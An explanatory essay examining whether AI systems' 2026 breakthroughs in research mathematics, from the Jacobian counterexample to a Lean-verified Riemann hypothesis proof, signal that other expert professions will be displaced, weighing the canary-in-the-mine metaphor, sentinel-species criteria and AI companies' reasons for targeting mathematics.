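# Mathematicians as the canary in the coal mine: does AI's success in mathematics foretell the displacement of other experts?

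## What Drew Sutherland said and what AI had done in mathematics

The canary argument is the claim that what artificial intelligence (AI) is doing to mathematicians will later happen to other expert professions. Its name comes from a remark that Drew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made in the summer of 2026, when AI systems were settling problems that mathematicians had failed to resolve for decades. Coal miners used to carry canaries underground because carbon monoxide overcomes a small bird sooner than a person, so a bird in distress warned them in time to get out.

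The Washington Post published Sutherland's remark on 19 August 2026, in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*. Sutherland thought that the AI companies, or "some of them", had chosen to focus on mathematics "because it's a proxy for almost any activity that requires a lot of intelligence". Sutherland also predicted that "these capable intelligences are going to be applied elsewhere and to other fields". "Maybe we're just the canaries in the coal mine", Sutherland said, with AI "coming for the mathematicians first".

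Sutherland states only the prediction about other fields without a hedge. He gives the motive as his opinion of what other people had in mind, and he qualifies the canary comparison with "maybe". He also hedged a shorter version at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July. *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, a Scientific American feature (Howlett, 2026), quotes him as saying over coffee that "mathematicians may be the canary in the coal mine for a lot of other ...".

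### The meeting at OpenAI

The Post reported that Sutherland took part in a meeting that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, held at its San Francisco offices in early August. It did not say that he made the remark during any session of that meeting, so he may have made it in a separate interview.

About 40 people came for the day. The organisers included Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician who does research at OpenAI, and Jacob Tsimerman, who had received a Fields Medal, the closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize in mathematics, in July. When he received the medal, Tsimerman announced that he was moving to OpenAI to work on AI safety. The organisers wanted mathematicians to discuss research and education on the assumption that AI will at some point be "robustly superhuman" at research mathematics. They had planned the day for months, but it fell just after OpenAI had published ten new results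 at once, which must have made the assumption easier to take seriously.

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics". He described a worst case in which AI produces so much advanced research that there is little reason to keep human experts, and human expertise in the subject dies out. Litt considers that outcome unlikely, but possible enough that mathematicians urgently need to adapt. Bubeck told the Post that attendees had also discussed other futures. Mathematics might become more like software engineering, with AI helping hundreds of people work on one problem. It might become more like physics, with researchers amassing immense resources for the hardest questions and using AI models the way physicists use particle accelerators. It might become something like museum curation, with AI making the discoveries and people choosing among them. Or mathematicians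 might turn to AI safety. Bubeck, Tsimerman and Litt discussed related questions on 11 August in OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Mathematics* (2026), a filmed panel with Po-Shen Loh of Carnegie Mellon University.

The AI company that hosted the meeting sells the technology its guests came to discuss, and the Post has a content partnership with OpenAI. Neither fact makes the reporting wrong, but the mathematicians who attended may not be representative, since they were willing to spend a day at an AI company and some of their colleagues want nothing to do with one.

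### What mathematicians do

Research mathematicians work on unanswered questions about numbers, shapes and more abstract objects. A conjecture is a statement that someone has reason to believe but nobody has proved. A proof is a series of steps leading to the statement, each of which follows logically from definitions, axioms and earlier results. Even if a computer confirms a conjecture in a trillion cases, it can remain unproved. A single counterexample is enough to disprove a claim about all objects of some kind, and several of the AI results below are counterexamples.

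Proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's work. Mathematicians also do theory-building, which means inventing definitions, questions and frameworks, and they teach, explain and check one another's papers. In a 1994 essay discussed in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, William Thurston described the job as "finding ways for people to understand and think about mathematics". Mathematicians usually present a new result in seminars and show it to a few experts before they post a paper and a journal sends it to reviewers.

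### Language models, reinforcement learning and Lean

ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all run on large language models, which are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first tune those numbers by having the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge amount of text. This training produces fluent prose about mathematics, but a wrong argument can read as smoothly as a right one.

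Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training. In the simplest version, developers give the model a problem whose answer they know, and the model writes out many attempts. A program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make what it did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. Over many problems, the model gets better at long chains of reasoning. Alberto (2026), an essayist on AI, attributed the early success in mathematics largely to reinforcement learning, because correct answers in mathematics are unusually easy to verify and therefore to reward. Companies also run models as agents, which work through a task in many steps and can use tools such as a programming environment. They sometimes run thousands of agents in parallel.

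Lean is a programming language for both proofs and ordinary code, as its creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained to The Peterman Post. A user writes a statement and its proof in Lean, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows the rules of the logic and rejects the proof if a step is missing. Users can build on Mathlib, a shared library they maintain of definitions and theorems that the kernel has already checked. At one workshop, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), mathematicians worked eight hours a day for five days to finish a formal proof of the prime number theorem, and later researchers can reuse parts of their code.

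Lean certifies only that a proof establishes a particular formal statement. People still have to make sure that the statement is the one mathematicians care about, a point Yates (2026) stressed in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* on the day of the largest result so far. Lean proofs are also long and pedantic, and a reader can know from one that a theorem is true without understanding why.

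### Results before the remark

In 2025 an advanced version of Gemini earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. Contest problems have known solutions, and skill at them does not guarantee skill at research. As late as January 2026, Litt judged that models were at about the level of contest problems. The next month, in a challenge called First Proof, mathematicians gave entrants a week to have their models solve ten research-level questions, chosen because they were unlikely to be in training data. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that the models, with varying amounts of human help, solved more than half.

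The first AI result that mathematicians treated as major came in May 2026, on the unit distance problem. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among a given number of dots on a plane can lie exactly the same distance apart. In everyday terms, the conjecture was that no arrangement does better than a regular grid (Math Scholar, *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*). An unreleased OpenAI model found an infinite family of arrangements that do much better, using a technique from algebraic number theory, a different branch of mathematics. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers, whose comments OpenAI had solicited, wrote that no earlier AI-generated proof had "come close" to the standard of a top journal (Scientific American, *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*). Bubeck told The Washington Post (2026) in June that the model was a general one that OpenAI had not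 fine-tuned for mathematics.

Several more followed in July. On July 10, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a model already on sale, produced a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that had been open for about 50 years. The model was instructed in the prompt to spend at least eight hours on the problem before giving up, but according to Alberto it took one hour.

On 20 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, tweeted a counterexample that Claude Fable had found to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture, then 87 years old, concerns maps that send points to points by polynomial formulas. If a certain determinant, which measures how the map stretches space near each point, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map should undo the first. Claude Fable's example, in more than two dimensions, meets this condition but has no polynomial inverse.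 It fits in a tweet and can be checked with algebra alone. Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, thought it "highly unlikely" that brute force had found it.

Three days later Dmitry Rybin, a start-up founder, announced a counterexample to a conjecture about network flows. He got it by asking ChatGPT to "do a breakthrough" and prompting it again each time it failed.

OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the list that preceded the San Francisco meeting, on 1 August. Nobody had made progress on the main question in any of the ten problems for at least a decade. One result is the existence of a non-sofic group, an infinite structure that no sequence of finite ones can approximate. Another gives, in every dimension, the largest possible volume of a convex body whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside it. OpenAI estimated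 that the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean certificate for each argument.

The ten were a selection, since OpenAI had tried other major problems without success, according to Noam Brown, a researcher there. He also said at the time that the model was neither building new branches of mathematics nor posing interesting conjectures. Human mathematicians began working on the non-sofic group almost at once. The result had connected earlier papers by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, who soon published a simpler version that built on it. Thom credited the new concepts to the people who had engaged with the proof.

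That was the state of things when the Post printed Sutherland's remark. The July version, over coffee in Philadelphia, also came before the ten results.

### Results after the remark

On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody had known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proved that such a flow can develop a singularity, a point where the smooth description fails, in finite time. In the proof, a smooth force drives a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex spirals inward and stretches, and its core shrinks as it spins faster.

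This took much more effort than the ten results. OpenAI tried its internal model on all six unsolved Millennium problems and solved one. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the company scaled up from about 100 agents to as many as 10,000 at once, the agents worked for about 88 hours, and the computing cost millions of dollars. Writing and checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise the 166-page paper. That figure relies on a guess that a research page takes 20 times the effort of a textbook page, and it counts hours of human labour, whereas the 17 hours are elapsed time with machines running. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, the saving is enormous.

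*AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) also reported a controversy over the result. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. According to OpenAI's chronology, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved prompted the company to start on 1 September. OpenAI maintained that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before it was released, but could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. The proof is correct either way, but the dispute leaves some doubt about how much the model found without help, and even a rumour that a famous problem is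 within reach is some help.

On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large batch of results from an internal model, many with Lean proofs. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) puts the count at 372, each of which resolves an open problem or makes substantial progress on one. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), so roughly one in eleven attempts produced such a result. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results this time came from a single prompt to a single agent, rather than large numbers of agents, and that the average one used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a service the public can buy.

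Then, on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which the function equals zero), which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis places every zero, apart from a known family of exceptions, on one vertical line in the plane of complex numbers, and this gives the tightest possible bounds on the number of primes up to a given size. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced, on the same day, a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's, and that hardly anyone noticed.

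Alpöge published the proof as a Lean library of 17 million lines rather than as a conventional paper. Written out, it would fill more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. Lean's users certified it the next day, too soon for anyone to have read it. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the library and got the same exported file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the proof was identical to Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved to be incapable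 of accepting a false proof.

Sutherland was one of the people who ran the checks, with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists 175,187 modules that compiled without error. One independent checker took about 28 minutes to check the whole proof on a large computer, and another took just over three minutes.

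## When one profession can warn the others

Sutherland's comparison works only if mathematicians are to other experts, such as lawyers, what canaries were to miners. The details of how miners used canaries matter because the birds could also fail as a warning.

### Canaries in the mines

Carbon monoxide has no colour, taste or smell, and it forms underground during fires and after explosions. Miners used to judge the air by whether a candle or lamp kept burning, but the gas does not put out a flame. The British physiologist John Scott Haldane showed that carbon monoxide killed most of the miners who died in colliery accidents, according to *Canaries, germs, and poison gas*, a history of his work. After investigating an explosion at Tylorstown Colliery in Wales in 1896, he proposed that miners carry birds or mice, according to Smithsonian magazine's *What Happened to the Canary in the Coal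 Mine?*

A canary reacts to carbon monoxide before a person does because of how it breathes. Yant, Patty and colleagues (1930), in *The Response of Japanese Waltzing Mice and Canaries to Carbon Monoxide*, compared how much air an animal breathes with how much blood it has. The ratio is much higher in a canary than in a person, so the canary absorbs a dangerous dose sooner. Birds also have extra air sacs, which let them take up oxygen (and poison) when breathing out as well as in. When the US Bureau of Mines tested small animals in 1914, canaries ranked ahead of white mice, chickens and dogs, according to CIM Magazine.

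Haldane's canaries would faint about 20 minutes before a person did, but Yant and colleagues called the margin "not very wide" because the miner is also absorbing gas while the bird sickens. Occasionally a canary tolerates the gas unusually well and shows no symptoms until the people around it are already ill. In cold air, some birds sit still, breathe less and react late.

A canary that collapsed always recovered if it quickly got fresh air, and it was no less sensitive the next time, according to the Bureau of Mines' *Gases Found in Coal Mines* (1916). Rescue parties watched the bird to know when to put on their breathing apparatus. From 1911 each British pit kept two canaries. In December 1986 the government announced that hand-held electronic detectors would replace the last 200 or so birds during the following year, as the BBC's *Coal mine canaries made redundant* reported.

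### Four conditions for a useful warning

Biologists call an animal that people use in this way a sentinel. Abdullahi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Daphnia as a Sentinel Species for Environmental Health Protection*, reduce the idea to three principles: the sentinel is more sensitive than people are, it shares their environment, and the poison has an effect on it that is easy to detect. A committee of the US National Research Council gave a similar list in the National Academies' *Animals as Sentinels* (1991), and added that the animal should respond to the poison much as a person would. Together with what Yant and colleagues wrote about the margin of time, this gives four conditions:

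1. The same hazard reaches both the sentinel and the people who rely on it, and harms them in a similar way.
2. The sentinel is more sensitive, so a smaller dose harms it.
3. The sentinel reacts earlier, and visibly.
4. The people who see it react can still do something.

A pet dog with acute lead poisoning meets all four, since the children in the same house are at risk of slower poisoning and their parents can remove the lead. Other cases meet only some. Cats around Minamata Bay in Japan fell ill from fish contaminated with mercury before people did, and the epidemic among people followed anyway. Sensitivity does not guarantee an early reaction. *Animals as sentinels of bioterrorism agents* (Rabinowitz, Gordon and colleagues, 2006) reviewed four decades of literature and found that animals could give early warning of some agents, but that people would probably show symptoms first with others.

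A very sensitive canary may also give a false alarm by dying of something that would never harm a miner. *Parallel assessment of male reproductive function in workers and wild rats* (Multigner, Kadhel and colleagues, 2008) describes what looks like a real case on the banana plantations of Guadeloupe. Wild rats from the plantations had less testosterone, and smaller testes for their weight, than rats from a protected islet. The researchers also compared 42 plantation workers who regularly applied pesticides with 45 men who did not, and found no significant difference in sperm or hormones. They concluded that rats are probably more sensitive than people and that anyone who wants to use a sentinel species should validate it first. However, sperm counts were about 20% lower in the exposed men, which could be chance or a real effect that a study of 87 men was too small to confirm.

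The property that makes a sentinel react early also makes it prone to false alarms. This was manageable for canaries because physiologists knew what a given concentration of gas did to a bird and what it did to a person. The National Research Council's committee complained that for most sentinel animals, nobody had properly evaluated how well their illnesses predict human ones. We have even less evidence for professions. Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because its answers are easy to check, so mathematicians may be more like the rats than the canaries.

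### Canaries, proxies, previews and first targets

Sutherland's remark combines several distinct ideas. A proxy is something people measure in place of something else because the two tend to go together. It does not need to come first, as when a doctor uses a blood pressure reading to assess a patient's health today. A preview shows what a later event will look like, if it happens. The Philadelphia Inquirer's article uses "preview" to describe how some mathematicians see their situation. A canary provides more information than either, because its collapse is evidence that a danger is already present and that there is still some time to leave.

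A profession may also be affected first because AI companies chose to target it, which has no parallel in the coal mine. Howlett reported that several of these companies have made mathematics their top priority. Had they put the same effort into law, lawyers might have been affected first. That mathematicians came first may therefore reflect the companies' plans more than mathematicians' vulnerability. It bears on other professions only if the companies mean to go on to them and the methods work there too. One start-up, Math Inc., is confident about this, and its slogan is "Solve math, solve everything".

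### The four premises

Spelled out, the canary argument needs four premises, and each has to meet one or more of the conditions for a sentinel.

| Premise | What it claims | What has to be true for the warning to work |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy premise | Success at mathematics indicates capability at most intellectually demanding work | Mathematics is sensitive to general ability in AI, and not just to skills that are useful only in mathematics |
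| Carry-over premise | The abilities AI has shown in mathematics will appear in other fields | The same hazard reaches the other professions |
| Displacement premise | Once AI can do a profession's work, the people in it lose their jobs or their role | The hazard harms mathematicians and the others in a similar way |
| Order premise | Mathematicians are hit first, early enough for others to prepare | Mathematicians react earlier, and the others can still act |

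Sutherland states the proxy and carry-over premises explicitly and implies the other two, displacement and order, with the phrase "coming for the mathematicians first". It is unclear from the remark whether "coming for" means taking mathematicians' jobs or only solving their problems.

Each premise can fail separately. If the proxy premise is false, AI may still master law because companies train it on legal work, but what happened to mathematicians would not be evidence that it will. If the displacement premise is false, AI could do everything a lawyer does while lawyers stay employed, perhaps because clients want a person to be responsible. If the order premise is false, other experts are still in danger, but the warning comes late. In 2025, economists at Stanford applied the canary metaphor to young workers in occupations exposed to AI, so mathematicians may not be the first group to serve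 as a warning.

The order premise also depends on lead time, the interval between AI reaching a level in mathematics and reaching the same level in another field. Even a reliable warning is of little use to a law student if the lead time is one year and the degree takes three. Other professions are also already using AI, so they are exposed to its effects while they watch what happens to mathematicians.

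### What other writers expect to spread

Writers who extend the mathematicians' experience to other people have different losses in mind. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, compared mathematics to a child's tower of blocks that a bigger brother smashes. Thompson wrote in October that the mathematicians' tower fell first, and that those of physicists, economists, illustrators or writers may be next. He expects grief to spread, because many people in modern societies get their sense of purpose and dignity from being clever, but he does not expect hundreds of millions of jobs to disappear within five years.

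Thompson worked this out in a conversation with Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University. Strogatz told him about a letter in which Archimedes predicted that later discoverers would add more theorems. Strogatz reads the letter as if it were addressed to people like him. Thompson concluded that science is both a craft and a conversation between people, many of whom never meet. When OpenAI publishes hundreds of proofs at once, it advances the craft but breaks off the conversation. A tenured professor can lose that conversation and keep the salary, so Thompson's version depends only on the weaker form of the displacement premise, the loss of a role.

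The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, applied the argument to his own field. Economists may no longer have the habits of economic reasoning if they can easily get the right answer from an AI. Cowen finds this disturbing, partly because his own status depends on those habits, but he also expects AI to bring enormous benefits to economic science. The comparison with a mine fails here because carbon monoxide only harmed miners, while AI can take away something a profession's members value and still benefit the people who use their results.

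Saunders (2026), in *The Mathematicians Are the AI Higher Ed Canary*, made a narrower claim, about universities. To earn a PhD, a student has to discover something new. Saunders took up an argument by Prakash, a former financial analyst who livestreams AI news, that no department can now promise new doctoral students in mathematics the chance to do so. Other departments award the PhD on the same terms, so this claim at least identifies a specific hazard that could reach them. It may not reach historians as fast as it reached mathematicians, because historians need archives.

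### How much the news from mathematics should change an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to measure how strong a warning is. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a lawyer thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will soon master law, then learns that AI has mastered mathematics (a simplification, since theory-building is still in doubt). If AI is going to master law soon, there was a very high chance, say 95%, that it would have mastered mathematics by now.

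The lawyer needs one more number, and it is the one that people tend to leave out: how likely AI was to master mathematics even if it is not going to master law soon. Say 60%, because mathematics is easier for AI for reasons of its own. Now imagine 1,000 possible worlds. In 300 of them AI soon masters law, and in 285 of those it has already mastered mathematics. In the other 700 it does not soon master law, but in 420 of those it has mastered mathematics all the same. The lawyer now knows that the real world is one of the 705 in which AI has mastered mathematics, and law follows in 285 of them:

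P(law soon, given mathematics) = (0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.70) = 0.285 / 0.705 ≈ 0.40

So the chance rises only from 30% to about 40%, a small change for such dramatic news. If mastery of mathematics had been only 20% likely in the worlds where law does not follow, there would be 140 of those worlds instead of 420, and the chance would rise to 285/425, or about 67%. If mastery had been 95% likely whether or not law follows, the lawyer's estimate should stay at 30%.

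The strength of the warning therefore depends on how much mathematics differs from other expert work. How hard the theorems were for people matters only to the extent that it makes it less likely that an AI with narrow abilities could have proved them.

People have overestimated what success in mathematics implies about an AI's other abilities. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson expected it to be one more benchmark. When they spoke again in June 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson*, Patel acknowledged that Sanderson had been right. Patel had thought it very unlikely that an AI would win gold without also having general ability, but one did.

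Patel still introduced the new interview by writing that mathematics is "showing us, very concretely, what AI progress in other fields will look like". His reason was that AI has progressed faster in mathematics than anywhere else. That makes mathematics a good place to look for a preview, but it may also mean that something about mathematics is special.

Sanderson said the answer depends on how AI solves the problems. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, still open at the time. A proof might come from a link between two known fields. The physicist Freeman Dyson once recognised a formula that the number theorist Hugh Montgomery had found for the zeros of the zeta function, because the same formula turns up in the study of atomic nuclei. A language model that knows both fields should be able to spot such a link without the two men having to meet, but Sanderson thought this "totally different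 from white-collar work". Or a proof might require a new theory, as Fermat's Last Theorem seems to have done. Sanderson expected that an AI able to build such a theory would also affect other parts of the economy.

The lawyer's calculation needs a different number for each of these two kinds of proof. An AI could plausibly find links between known fields and still be poor at law, so something like the 60% fits a proof of that kind, while the 20% or lower fits one that builds theory. The Lean checks on Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis don't show which kind it is.

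The lawyer can also get better evidence by giving AI some contracts to draft. British mines similarly gave up canaries once miners could carry a device that measured the gas itself. Where people can run such tests, AI's success in mathematics adds little to what they know about its current abilities in their field. It is more useful for guessing what AI will be able to do there in a few years, which nobody can test yet.

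## Why AI companies chose mathematics

Sutherland thought that at least some AI companies work on mathematics because it is a proxy for almost any activity that takes intelligence. If he is right, the canary argument gains some support, because the people who build AI models know better than outsiders what the models can learn, and they presumably mean to move on from mathematics to other work. But a company could also choose mathematics because it is convenient or because it impresses people, in which case the choice is no evidence that law or medicine will follow. Companies' public explanations are partly advertising, so their actions are sometimes a better guide to their motives.

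### A test of reasoning

Sébastien Bubeck gave OpenAI's fullest explanation in April 2026, in the OpenAI podcast episode *What happens now that AI is good at math?*, alongside his colleague Ernest Ryu. Bubeck called mathematics "just the perfect benchmark" for the previous four years of progress, because its problems span every difficulty and everybody agrees on what a question is asking and, below the level of research, on whether an answer is correct. He recalled his astonishment four years earlier when Minerva, a Google model, could find the line through some given points. He now measures progress in "AGI time", which is how long an AI can imitate a person's thinking. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can.) By his estimate, this had grown from seconds to about a week.

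The reasons so far show only that mathematics is convenient for AI companies. A test that is easy to mark isn't necessarily a good measure of wider ability. Spelling tests are easy to mark, for example, but a good score is little evidence of how well a pupil is doing in other subjects.

Bubeck's other reason is closer to Sutherland's. Solving a hard mathematics problem can take days or years of thought, and a single mistake ruins the whole argument. To do it well, a model has to notice and correct its own errors. Bubeck said that OpenAI was "hoping" models would carry this ability over to other fields, which is more or less the proxy premise, offered as a hope. He thinks schools teach people mathematics for the same reason.

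Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had made a similar case in March, in a public conversation at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which OpenAI published as *Terence Tao and Mark Chen on AI and Mathematical Discovery* (2026). He said that OpenAI was "out of good evals", meaning tests written by people, and that "doing science is the eval now". He likes mathematics for this because people can often verify that a model has proved something new. He also said that OpenAI has its models reason in ordinary language partly so that the same reasoning can work in fields like biology, where it is less clear what counts as a breakthrough.

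OpenAI's later work only partly fits this explanation. For the October results, it tried a model on thousands of open problems, which is a sensible way to measure the model because the score has plenty of room to improve. The Navier–Stokes proof looks more like a race than a measurement, because OpenAI started on it after hearing rumours of someone else's success. However, a rumour that a problem can be solved is also a good reason to try it.

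OpenAI may not have "chosen" mathematics in the sense Sutherland meant. Bubeck said that the company's training techniques are general and that it does nothing "very, very special" for mathematics, where progress is simply easiest to see. The way OpenAI earned its gold-medal score at the 2025 Olympiad supports him. According to *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview by the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, three researchers spent two months on the final sprint, building on OpenAI's wider infrastructure and prioritizing general techniques over tools made for mathematics.

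If so, mathematicians were affected early because of something about mathematics, not because OpenAI targeted them. This supports the carry-over premise in one way, since OpenAI already applies the same methods to other subjects. Chen said the company had brought in a physicist to choose important problems that AI might be able to solve, and that it used the models' failures on them to find out what to fix. But progress may be slower where it is hard to measure, because developers have less to train against.

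Alberto (2026), in *The month AI conquered math*, gives mathematicians more of the credit. OpenAI and Anthropic have had them on the payroll for two years, and records of how a mathematician thinks through a problem are among the most valuable training data. This is consistent with Bubeck's point about techniques, because a general technique can use data that a company paid specialists to write. So progress in another profession may depend on how many of its members a company is willing to hire.

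### Problems with definite answers

Three start-ups, Harmonic, Axiom and Math Inc., have bet on mathematics much more directly than OpenAI has. All three use formal proofs to train their models. Axiom, which wants to build an "AI mathematician", compares a proof checker to the acid test in a gold rush, which settled disagreements between experienced prospectors about unfamiliar rocks by showing whether the metal dissolved. The proof checker Lean can settle whether a proof is correct, which gives Axiom what it calls "efficiently scalable rewards for learning". Math Inc. writes on its website that verified proofs "double as clear reward signals for reinforcement learning".

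Tudor Achim, a co-founder of Harmonic, gave another reason in Sequoia Capital's *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About to Change Math*, an interview from before AI's Olympiad gold. A program can get very good at a board game by playing against itself, but eventually reaches the best possible strategy and has nothing left to learn. In mathematics there is always a harder theorem, so Achim expects a model to keep improving for as long as a company pays for computing. He also pointed out that Lean confirms that a finished proof is correct but doesn't show whether an unfinished attempt is getting closer.

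These are good reasons to start with mathematics, but if anything they count against the canary argument. No test can establish within seconds whether a legal opinion or a diagnosis is correct. If a company began with mathematics because a program can mark the answers, AI might reach other professions much later.

### Practice for other kinds of work

Harmonic's founders are also betting on transfer, in which training on one kind of task improves performance on another. Achim argued that people who become very good at mathematics tend to be good at other quantitative subjects, and he expected the same of AI. He conceded that such a system might not immediately write the world's best history essays, but expected it to be very good at science and engineering.

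His co-founder Vlad Tenev, who also runs the share-trading company Robinhood, went further and used himself as the example. Tenev studied almost nothing but mathematics at university, on the theory that business problems would seem easy afterwards. Five years later, as an entrepreneur, he found it easy to learn programming and even to understand contracts, whose logic he considers simple compared with abstract algebra, though he added that he is no lawyer. However, people who get into graduate school in mathematics are usually already quick at other things, so it is hard to tell how much the training helped.

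Google DeepMind and Axiom rely on a different idea, that mathematics underlies everything else. In *Accelerating discovery with the AI for Math Initiative*, Kohli and Rives (2025) announced funding and AI tools for five research institutions and called mathematics "the foundational language of the universe". Axiom claims that every complex system people want to understand, from protein folding to economic models, reduces to mathematical structures. That may be true, but someone still has to find out which structures describe each system. An AI could prove many theorems about a model of a cell without learning whether real cells behave that way.

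Kohli and Rives make a better argument with matrix multiplication, a core calculation in computing. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two grids of numbers with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applied twice, his method needs 49 multiplications for four-by-four grids. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, found a method that needs only 48. A company that runs enormous numbers of these calculations has an obvious interest in this kind of mathematics, and that interest would be just as strong if AI never became useful to lawyers.

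Advancing AI research is the motive that best supports the canary argument. In the conversation with Tao, Chen said that OpenAI's "really, really inner core goal" is to use AI to develop stronger AI, which would then help develop the next one. Experiments on large models are expensive, and a bad one wastes a lot of computing, so he considers mathematics and physics safe places to push the frontier. Tao had just made the general point that failure in mathematics has minor consequences. A failed proof attempt does far less harm than a collapsed bridge or a surgeon's wrong cut.

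Bubeck, describing the same plan, said OpenAI wants an "automated researcher", one model or a group of models that can work alone for weeks or months. He expects to need this for hard problems in biology, where the AI would have to work with a laboratory. If the plan succeeds, it could affect professions that have nothing in common with mathematics, because better AI research would improve models at everything. But Tao's examples suggest that the effect could be delayed in fields such as surgery, where mistakes do serious harm and people have good reason to test an AI for longer.

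### What "solve everything" means

Math Inc. has a narrower aim than its slogan, "Solve math, solve everything", which sounds like the boldest version of Sutherland's claim. According to its website, the company is after problems that someone can specify unambiguously and check by pure logic, such as the behaviour of programs, the verification of computer chips and strategy in games. The list also includes protein folding, although logic alone can't establish how a real protein folds. A great deal of expert work would not qualify. For example, much of what a client pays a lawyer for is working out what the client wants, which has to happen before anyone can write a specification.

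The commercial idea behind the slogan is mostly about software. A Lean proof can show that a program meets its specification, just as it can prove a theorem. Leonardo de Moura built Lean for this purpose, according to Tenev, and mathematicians took it up later. Harmonic also wants to verify software in which errors would be dangerous.

Investors in Math Inc. also cite the need for verification. Dahme argues in *Why We Invested in Math Inc* that once machines write most of the world's code, the hard part will be knowing whether it is correct. In *Autoformalization is Required for Sovereignty*, electricsheep likewise describes the investment as a bet that verification will become the bottleneck. Neither bet depends on AI soon doing other experts' jobs. If anything, both investors expect a shortage of trustworthy checking, which could mean more work for experts who can do it.

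Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quanta Magazine that AI companies are interested in mathematics because people are recognising that "the key to general intelligence" is to combine the insights of machine learning with the precision of mathematics. A neural network is good at producing ideas, but many of them are wrong, and a formal checker can reject those.

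Sutherland treats mathematics as a stand-in for other work, whereas Avigad sees it as a component that a general AI needs. Michael Harris, a Columbia University mathematician who is critical of the AI industry, describes its thinking much as Avigad does. According to his *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, AI companies have committed extraordinary resources to the idea that mechanising proof is the key to a more general ability to reason. If the companies are right, it makes sense for mathematics to come before other fields. But mathematical precision would help most in fields where people can state exactly what they want to check, so the warning is weaker for historians than for chip designers.

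### Impressing investors

Howlett, who had spent a year covering AI in mathematics, offers a less flattering explanation in Scientific American. He thinks the industry is convinced that conquering mathematics, with its supposedly objective truths, is the way to persuade investors that it is on the path to superintelligence. In *As mathematicians grapple with AI, divisions are multiplying* (Allison, 2026), Joshua Grochow, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, describes the companies' pitch as a claim to have solved "the intellectually hardest thing ever" and "therefore we can solve everything". A mathematician who writes under the name tasmin says in *Mathematicians need to act* that every press release of this kind enriches the companies' shareholders.

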